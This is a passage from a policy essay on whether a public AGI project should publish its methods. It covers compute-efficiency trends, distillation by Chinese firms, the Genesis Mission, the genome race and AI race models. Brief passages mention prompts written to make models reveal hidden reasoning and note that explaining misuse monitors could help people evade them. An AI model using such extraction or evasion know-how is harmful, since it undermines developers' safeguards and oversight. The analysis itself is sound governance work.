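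Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that reached a modest score fell by a factor of 50. The study relies on rough outside estimates of compute for several closed models. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the researchers added ten of these, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier, but still more than anything else.

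Publishing how a training dataset was made does not give readers the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks. A reader who learns that a laboratory hired specialists to write thousands of difficult problems would still need to hire specialists to produce a similar dataset.

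A good paper conveys the idea, the equations, the main settings and the results, and helps readers avoid many failed attempts. It conveys much less about how to recognize that a training run is going wrong, or which small choices will matter at a larger scale. Engineers mostly learn these things by doing the work. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, although some of this gap reflects specialization and deliberate experiments.

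The largest developers may also gain the most from a new method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in one training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Both runs were tiny, so applying the result to frontier models is a huge extrapolation. If it holds, a small group that reads about a new method will save less compute than the published figures suggest.

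### How quickly the compute barrier falls

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, and better methods cut the cost threefold each year, to about $12 million after four years. If the project publishes a method today that cuts the cost by another factor of three, the cost falls to $333 million at once and reaches each lower level a year earlier. A group with $12 million can then afford the capability after three years instead of four.

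Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers the training that follows a model's initial run, is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

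The table applies these rates to the example, on the assumption that cost falls in step with compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time until $1 billion becomes $12 million | A method that saves a factor of three brings dates forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 4.4 years | 13 months |
| Illustrative example | 3-fold | 4 years | 12 months |
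| *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.9 years | 6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3 months |

The estimates differ so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. But all the estimates imply that a $1 billion barrier keeps small groups out for only a few years, and that any single publication makes less difference the faster the field moves.

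The last column shows the most that keeping the method secret could achieve. If another laboratory would find and publish the same method six months later, secrecy delays only those who could have afforded the capability during those six months. At the threefold rate, the group with $12 million would still be able to afford it after three years. Secrecy keeps a method from small groups for longer only if everyone who finds it declines to publish it.

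*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that better methods help new developers match earlier performance, but also let existing developers surpass it. The developers that spend the most therefore reach dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare before others acquire them.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines who benefits from published AI research. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It then released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker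 before telling the public.

OpenAI's critics drew on computer security to argue that attackers would build models like GPT-2 anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that OpenAI's decision to withhold the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A new idea mainly helps experts who had almost found it already. Working code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot pay for training.

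Publishing AGI training methods would at first help rival developers, the firms and states that have the chips but lack the technique. It would help small groups of attackers, such as terrorists, only years later, once training costs had fallen a long way. Publishing weights, by contrast, would help both at once.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. Publishing a software flaw tends to help them because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbors protect themselves from one.

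Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the master keys more often than the software flaws, because AI can take a person's place in ordinary social life. Criminals have already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it.

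"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. It sets aside other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so its conclusion is only part of a case for secrecy. Still, the analogy with software has weakened since 2020, because open-source maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws that AI models find.

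Unlike a centrifuge design, a method for training AGI could give defenders a model as powerful as the attackers have. But most defenders have no use for the method. A hospital that wants to repair its software needs a capable model, but would not train one even with complete instructions. The project could instead give the hospital access to a model on the project's own servers.

### Safety methods that also raise capability

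It is difficult to compromise by publishing methods that make models safer and withholding methods that make them more capable, because some methods do both. One example is process supervision, in which a developer rewards a model for each correct step in its reasoning instead of only for the right final answer. This makes the reasoning easier for people to check and gives the model less incentive to reach a right answer by a wrong route. It also makes models better at mathematics. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts OpenAI's paper on process rewards among the early signs that the company was working toward reasoning models.

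Data filtering is easier to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold. The software that removes text about pathogens could also remove badly written text, which would reduce the compute needed for training. The project could therefore keep the software private and publish which subjects it removed and how well the model resisted attempts to restore knowledge of them. Other laboratories would learn that the safeguard works, but would have to build their own filter.

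It may be better to publish the failure rates of systems that monitor a model for misuse than to explain how they work, since an explanation could help people avoid being caught.

Publishing safety evidence can unintentionally reveal capability methods. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Such a speedup matters for safety because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

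A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts could help settle the disagreement if they could see the data. A public AGI project would have no shareholders to protect, but it would still have to choose between publishing and withholding the best evidence about a danger whenever that evidence also showed rivals how to advance.

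### How methods spread without publication

Keeping training methods secret is less valuable because it does not reliably stop other laboratories from catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses how laboratories with less compute learn from the leaders. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to make others invest in it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several times less compute.

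Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed models of each new kind. Matching OpenAI's o1 took 8.5 months from its preview in September 2024. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 6 months. These figures come from benchmarks, and the SemiAnalysis team still preferred a closed model for its own work, so the true delays may be longer.

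Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions, and the richest laboratories can pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese firm DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some transfers of knowledge are allegedly criminal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

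Distillation needs neither a leak nor a rediscovery. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

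Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's outputs, loses much of the original model's ability, especially when the student is small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

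On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the advisory, Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers to hide where requests came from, and wrote some requests to make a model write out the reasoning that its developer normally hides.

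The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They were more cautious about the state's role, saying only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

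It is disputed how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI's rough numbers fit the second view better, since they imply that other improvements made up for a large part of the compute gap.

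If Chinese labs are catching up mainly through distillation, rivals gain capability mainly through access to the model, so a project that kept its methods secret but let the public use its AGI would still give much of that capability away. If they are catching up mainly through their own engineering, restricting access would achieve less, because rivals would find comparable methods themselves.

Structured access would let the project limit how much each user could extract, but users could evade the limit by coordinating many accounts. The US agencies also suggest that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A commercial firm might accept occasionally suspecting the wrong user, but a public scientific project that did so would be giving false results to some innocent researchers.

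### What secrecy about methods buys

The catch-up times allow a rough estimate of the delay that secrecy could have added. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a new training run, so rivals would have needed about that long even if the leaders had published their methods on the day they released their models. Subtracting three months from the delays that Cloutier and colleagues measured leaves about two to five and a half months.

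A laboratory that published each method as soon as it worked would lose more of its lead, because companies often finish a model long before they release it. OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. Keeping a major method secret therefore probably preserves a lead of between a few months and a year. The lead could be longer for a project that never let outsiders use its model, since nobody could then distill it.

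A lead of a few months is useful if the project uses it to test its model or prepare defenses. It could matter far more near AGI, because a laboratory whose models speed up its own research may widen its lead in that time. A smaller lead would also make a race between states harder to slow down.

However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the project's reasoning, as METR's redacted report shows, and it probably slows safety research. A university group cannot test whether a safeguard works with a training technique it has never heard of. It can still study open-weight models, which lag by only about four months on average, but that delay would matter more for dangers that first appear in the newest models.

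The harms and benefits of publishing a training method depend on the method. A technique that makes models more honest and saves little compute is worth publishing immediately, because any developer's mistakes could affect everyone. If a technique cuts the cost of training AGI by a factor of three, it is worth withholding at first, because the project's rivals would be best able to use it. Once several other laboratories have found it, secrecy mainly keeps it from safety researchers who could examine it, although publication would still make AGI cheaper for anyone who had not yet found it.

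## Frontier capability held by private firms

Only a laboratory that has frontier training methods can decide whether to publish them, and nearly all of these laboratories are now private. When CERN was founded, no company wanted a giant accelerator, so a dozen governments could build the leading machine by pooling their money. But a public AGI project would start behind several firms that already have the models, the customers and access to most of the chips.

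### The private lead

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. These counts come from a list that Epoch AI selects by hand, not a census. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the models and made it open source for only four.

Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The frontier laboratories use a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Their combined total is a little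 over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. A public project with enough money could do the same instead of building data centers first. But Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a growing share of the world's compute, which may leave less to rent.

Public budgets are far smaller than private ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent the year before. The European institution that Juijn and colleagues proposed would get €30–35 billion over three years, less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

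Juijn and colleagues' figure looked more competitive when they chose it in 2024, but Europe was already far behind. The European Union's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

Pay is harder to compare because firms rarely publish it. Juijn and colleagues reported that companies like Google DeepMind were offering the best researchers millions of dollars in equity to change jobs. An intergovernmental laboratory has no shares to offer and normally pays on fixed scales. It could still attract people who want to work for the public. Migration trends may also help a laboratory outside the United States, since Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. But the project would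 need at least some people who have run frontier training, because much of what they know is unpublished, and nearly all of them work for the firms.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a large public program for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (White House, 2025), which compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The program aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

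Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, nobody in the Genesis Mission seems to be trying to build AGI. By October 2026 it had funded 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects that the newest awards, worth $159 million, will pay for include a simulation of a fusion device, enzyme design tools, and software that runs particle accelerators.

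The program gets its frontier models from the firms. Power Magazine describes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a similar one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and plans for 100,000 chips at Argonne in 2027. The laboratories will use these clusters to train specialized models on government data and to adapt existing frontier models to physics, chemistry and other sciences.

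Private money also pays for much of the work. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. This is about eight times the $293 million the department offered research teams in a competition. Large teams had to include a private partner to enter. In the first 278 awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofit organizations. Even this level of public funding is contentious, and Darío Gil, who leads the program, has had to reject reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for it.

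The Genesis program permits scientists to publish their results, but the executive order does not require it, whereas CERN's members made publication a condition of the laboratory's existence. The order tells the secretary of energy to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and comply with classification and export-control rules. The secretary must list publications in an annual report, but that report goes to the president. Many Genesis scientists will no doubt publish anyway, since university researchers depend on publishing for their careers.

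### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project was an earlier public science project that faced a well-funded private competitor and stayed open. It divided the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA among laboratories in six countries. From 1992, American funders required the laboratories they paid to release their maps and early sequences within six months.

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed on a much stricter set of principles, which the Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* reproduces. All human sequence from large publicly funded centers should be in the public domain, free, and released as soon as possible. Some centers would automatically post, daily, every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters. The participants wanted to prevent any center from gaining a "privileged position" in exploiting and controlling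 the data.

Daily release also had a practical purpose. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a small worm. Among them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston had found that sharing unfinished data helped laboratories catch errors and divide up the work, and they brought the practice to the human genome. There it also addressed a fear that gene patents would hold back research.

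Germany, Japan and France had policies that conflicted with the rule, and several scientists worried about releasing poor data or losing credit. But the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, so other countries had to accommodate the rule if they wanted to stay in the project.

yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* recounts how, in 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the whole genome by 2001. Venter thought the public project was too slow, too expensive and too preoccupied with questions like who would get the credit. Celera would use a faster but perhaps less accurate method and sell access to the sequence. It also planned to file preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes, and full patents on a few hundred,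 before releasing their sequences.

The Sanger Centre, the Wellcome Trust's sequencing laboratory in England, had already asked the Trust for more money when Venter made his announcement. Within days the Trust agreed to increase the funding, and the Sanger Centre raised its target from one-sixth of the genome to one-third. The public project kept releasing its data, although Celera could download them like anyone else.

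By 2000 the quarrel between Celera and the public project had become a political embarrassment, and the White House pressed them to settle it before the presidential election. On June 26 they jointly announced that each had completed a working draft. That year President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair endorsed the public release of genome data. Both sides published their drafts in 2001. Venter left Celera's presidency in January 2002 as the company turned to drug development. The public project released its finished sequence in 2003, two years early.

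Historians and participants still disagree about whether Celera sped up the public project. Critics argued that Celera could not have finished in three years without the public data. If they were right, the open project helped its competitor and got much less in return.

### Why the genome stayed public, and whether an AGI would

The public laboratories could keep up with Celera because they had worked on the genome for years before the company existed, and because many centers could sequence different regions at once. When the Wellcome Trust provided more money, they soon produced more sequence. A public AGI project, by contrast, would start after the private firms. Doubling the European proposal would pay for only about a year and a half of OpenAI's compute at the 2026 rate, and a frontier training run is much harder to divide among laboratories in different countries.

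The public side could also release its data without much danger, because a DNA sequence, unlike a model's weights, does nothing by itself. An AGI project that followed the Bermuda rules would post its partly trained model on the internet every day. Once that model surpassed the best open-weight model, each release would give attackers new capabilities. So just as the project caught up with its competitors, it would have to give up the daily publication that protected the genome.

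Finally, publication made the genome harder to own. A company cannot easily charge for a sequence that anyone can download, and a sequence already in a public database is harder to patent. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the free data undercut some patents and businesses while encouraging others. But there is essentially one human genome to sequence, so Celera could not stay ahead by producing a better one each year.

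If a public project published a model a year behind the frontier, it would take customers away from AI firms' year-old models, but the firms would still charge for their newest ones. The firms also rely more on secrecy than on patents, and the project could not publish secrets it had never learned. They could even use the project's published methods on their larger clusters and extend their lead.

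Public funders also had power over the laboratories that they lack over frontier AI firms. The National Institutes of Health could insist on daily data release because the scientists needed its grants. Frontier firms do not need public grants, so a government that wants them to disclose something must pay them enough or pass a law.

The Bermuda rules would still suit many parts of AI for science. One Genesis project, led by the University of California San Diego, plans to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size and train models on it. If the structures are harmless, publishing them daily would help other laboratories check them and prevent anyone from later selling exclusive access.

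### Routes to a public project

Building a rival gives governments the most control. They could publish the project's mandate, budget, decisions and safety findings, and probably its weights too while it trailed the firms. But the public would learn nothing about the more powerful models inside the firms. The lag might be shorter than one would expect from the spending figures, since Chinese developers with a fraction of the compute trail by well under a year. But some of them allegedly stayed that close by distilling American models in breach of the firms' terms, which an intergovernmental laboratory could hardly do.

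Governments could instead hire the firms, as Intelsat did for its satellites, which would give a public project frontier technology at once. The project could publish the contract and require the firm to report test results, but the firm would want to keep its methods and weights. A small customer cannot demand much, and even the Pentagon's cancelled contract with Anthropic was worth only slightly more than one percent of the company's revenue in one quarter of 2026. A group of governments paying for the largest training runs would have a much stronger bargaining position.

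Merging the leading AI developers would put the best models, staff and chips under one council. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes doing this in stages. The United States, its allies and the companies would agree on a pilot project, increase the investment if it worked, then bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by large companies or by one state. The council could report safety findings about the most advanced models, which a rival with less advanced models could not. It would also have good reasons to keep the models' methods and weights secret.

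The firms' owners would expect compensation, and the new owners would take on the firms' debts and contracts, including Anthropic's enormous computing commitments. Belfield also warns that such institutions may take years or decades to build, and AGI could arrive sooner.

A legislature could regulate the firms without buying them. In Belfield's scheme for national regulation, firms would have to notify the government of planned training runs, submit risk assessments, secure their models and report on their data centers. Regulators might eventually have to approve each large run and each release. Firms that refused would lose the right to accumulate advanced chips, which few manufacturers can supply. Officials would learn a great deal, perhaps even about weights, but the public would learn only what officials released. Belfield's starting point has also weakened, because President Trump revoked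 the American reporting requirements in January 2025.

The least ambitious route leaves development private but requires the firms to publish certain facts about it. Taxpayers would not have to pay for chips, and the requirement would cover the models that matter most. The table compares what the public could expect from each route.

| Route | Existence and mandate | Rules, budget and decisions | Safety findings | Training methods | Model weights |
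|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a rival | Public | Public | Public, but about weaker models | Could be public | Could be public while the project trails |
| Contract with firms | Public | Contract public, firm's decisions private | Whatever the contract requires | Secret | Secret |
| Merge the firms | Public | Could be public | Could be public, about the best models | Probably secret | Probably secret |
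| Compel by law | Known to regulators | Regulators' decisions public | Known to regulators, summaries public | Known to regulators at most | Known to regulators at most |
| Require disclosure | Public if the law covers unreleased models | Safety policies public | Public | Mostly secret | Secret |

No route is likely to make frontier weights public, so none is likely to satisfy people who want a public project for that reason. The routes differ most in what people can learn about safety and whether those lessons concern the leading models.

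### Voluntary and binding duties

The United States has begun with voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

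The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.

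A company could meet all of these deadlines without publishing any safety findings. It must announce its timetable, but the published commitments don't require it to release the auditor's report, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon, which own a large share of the world's AI compute, have not signed. The accord did produce dated commitments in about ten weeks, much faster than most legislatures act, and journalists can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor.

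The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

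The law applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it signed anything. But regulators get far more information than the public, which sees the training summary while most of the documentation and incident reports stay confidential. The duties also depend largely on whether a model is on the European market, so a laboratory that uses its strongest model only internally may have few obligations. This gap matters because OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released, and the first AGI might also remain inside a company for months.

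### Is a public laboratory a distraction?

Some campaigners for stricter AI regulation think governments should stop talking about a CERN for AI. They argue that a new laboratory would stay behind the leading firms unless those firms agreed to pause, and would add another competitor. Merging the leading firms might make AI safer, but their chief executives are bitter rivals, and even a small firm like France's Mistral would resist being absorbed. The campaigners think the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

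Precedent also supports the campaigners. Governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer before negotiating detailed limits on chemicals, and the EU passed the AI Act before officials settled its technical thresholds. Creating an office to supervise firms was far easier than merging them would be.

The argument is convincing about control. A public laboratory that is a year behind cannot restrain the firms at the frontier, and voters learn nothing about those firms from its openness. Inspectors can examine the leading models directly, and they cost very little compared with $50 billion of compute.

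The argument for inspection is weaker where it treats research as secondary. Juijn and colleagues regard making frontier AI reliable as an unsolved scientific problem, and inspectors can enforce a safety standard only if someone has worked out how to test for it. A public laboratory behind the frontier could develop such tests and train inspectors to use them. Inspection also needs some of the political will that a merger needs, and the American government has so far settled for voluntary audits. But inspection demands much less of governments and firms than a merger does, so it makes sense to put inspection first and judge a public laboratory by what it could add.

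The institution for AI-assisted science that Koukoulopoulos called for in September 2026 could be useful even without frontier systems. Researchers would get free basic access to public AI systems and could apply for more compute for large projects. Koukoulopoulos objects to leaving these tools in private hands because of unequal access and the risk that companies might reuse unpublished ideas. The other objections are that some research involves sensitive or classified data, and that companies gain more from spectacular results than from careful checking and explanation.

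A public system could answer the confidentiality objections with a model somewhat weaker than the best, as long as it ran on publicly controlled machines. It could also reward careful work. Unequal access is harder to fix, because mathematicians competing with AI-assisted efforts would need a system close to the frontier. Koukoulopoulos gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days.

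Koukoulopoulos hopes Canada and the EU will pay for the institution together. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing over five years, up to half of it for public supercomputers. The EU is offering up to €10 billion for as many as seven AI "gigafactories" and expects at least €20 billion more from other sources. At current prices, all the European money would buy roughly one gigawatt of data centers, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is too little to lead the field, but it could run good open-weight models for many scientists.

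## Rivalry between states

A government that could afford to match the private laboratories would still have to consider what rival governments might do with anything it published. CERN also had a rival, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union, China and nine other communist states set it up in 1956, two years after CERN's founding. Dubna's accelerator was the most powerful in the world from 1957 until CERN's main machine overtook it in 1959. Both laboratories kept publishing because the one that fell behind lost little besides some prestige.

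CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, although it kept a separate agreement with the institute at Dubna. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the accelerators, which Russia could not take with it. But if an AGI project had given its members the weights or methods, an expelled state would keep them and could continue the work alone.

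### How a smaller lead reduces safety

A state that comes second in AGI might lose far more than prestige, and fear of this could make governments hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If that level is 0.4, the AI has a 40 percent chance of working as intended and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

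Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be almost *s* − Δ, because its safety is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

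*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, capped at 1, without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4 and still win. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to 0.05, it can keep its safety at only 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. At CERN, the enmity over a new particle was close to zero, so even a tiny lead would have allowed every precaution.

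The model is very simple. The team with the higher score always wins, safety precautions always slow a team down, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses its level of safety once. Nobody can measure enmity or capability on the model's scales, so the numbers indicate only the direction of an effect, not its size.

It is also unclear whether a follower becomes more or less careful as it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that helping a follower catch up might make it more careful. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes a model in which a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.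 Publishing the leader's methods could help such a follower catch up and use the technology.

### What rivals know about each other

A project can reveal how capable its AI is without revealing how to build it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that even this information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random value between zero and an upper limit. The higher the limit, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

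| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so do two teams that know they are close. But any serious project will know its own abilities, so the practical choice is whether to tell others. In this model, telling them increases the risk when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but can reduce it when enmity is lower and skill matters less.

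*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model by allowing for luck. In their model, a race is decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 on their scale, and a 98 percent chance when it is 20.

If decisiveness is low, a team gains little by cutting corners, and public information mainly helps because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. If decisiveness is high, rivals who learn they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In one worked example, public information is safer than private information up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

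Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was keeping the work secret.

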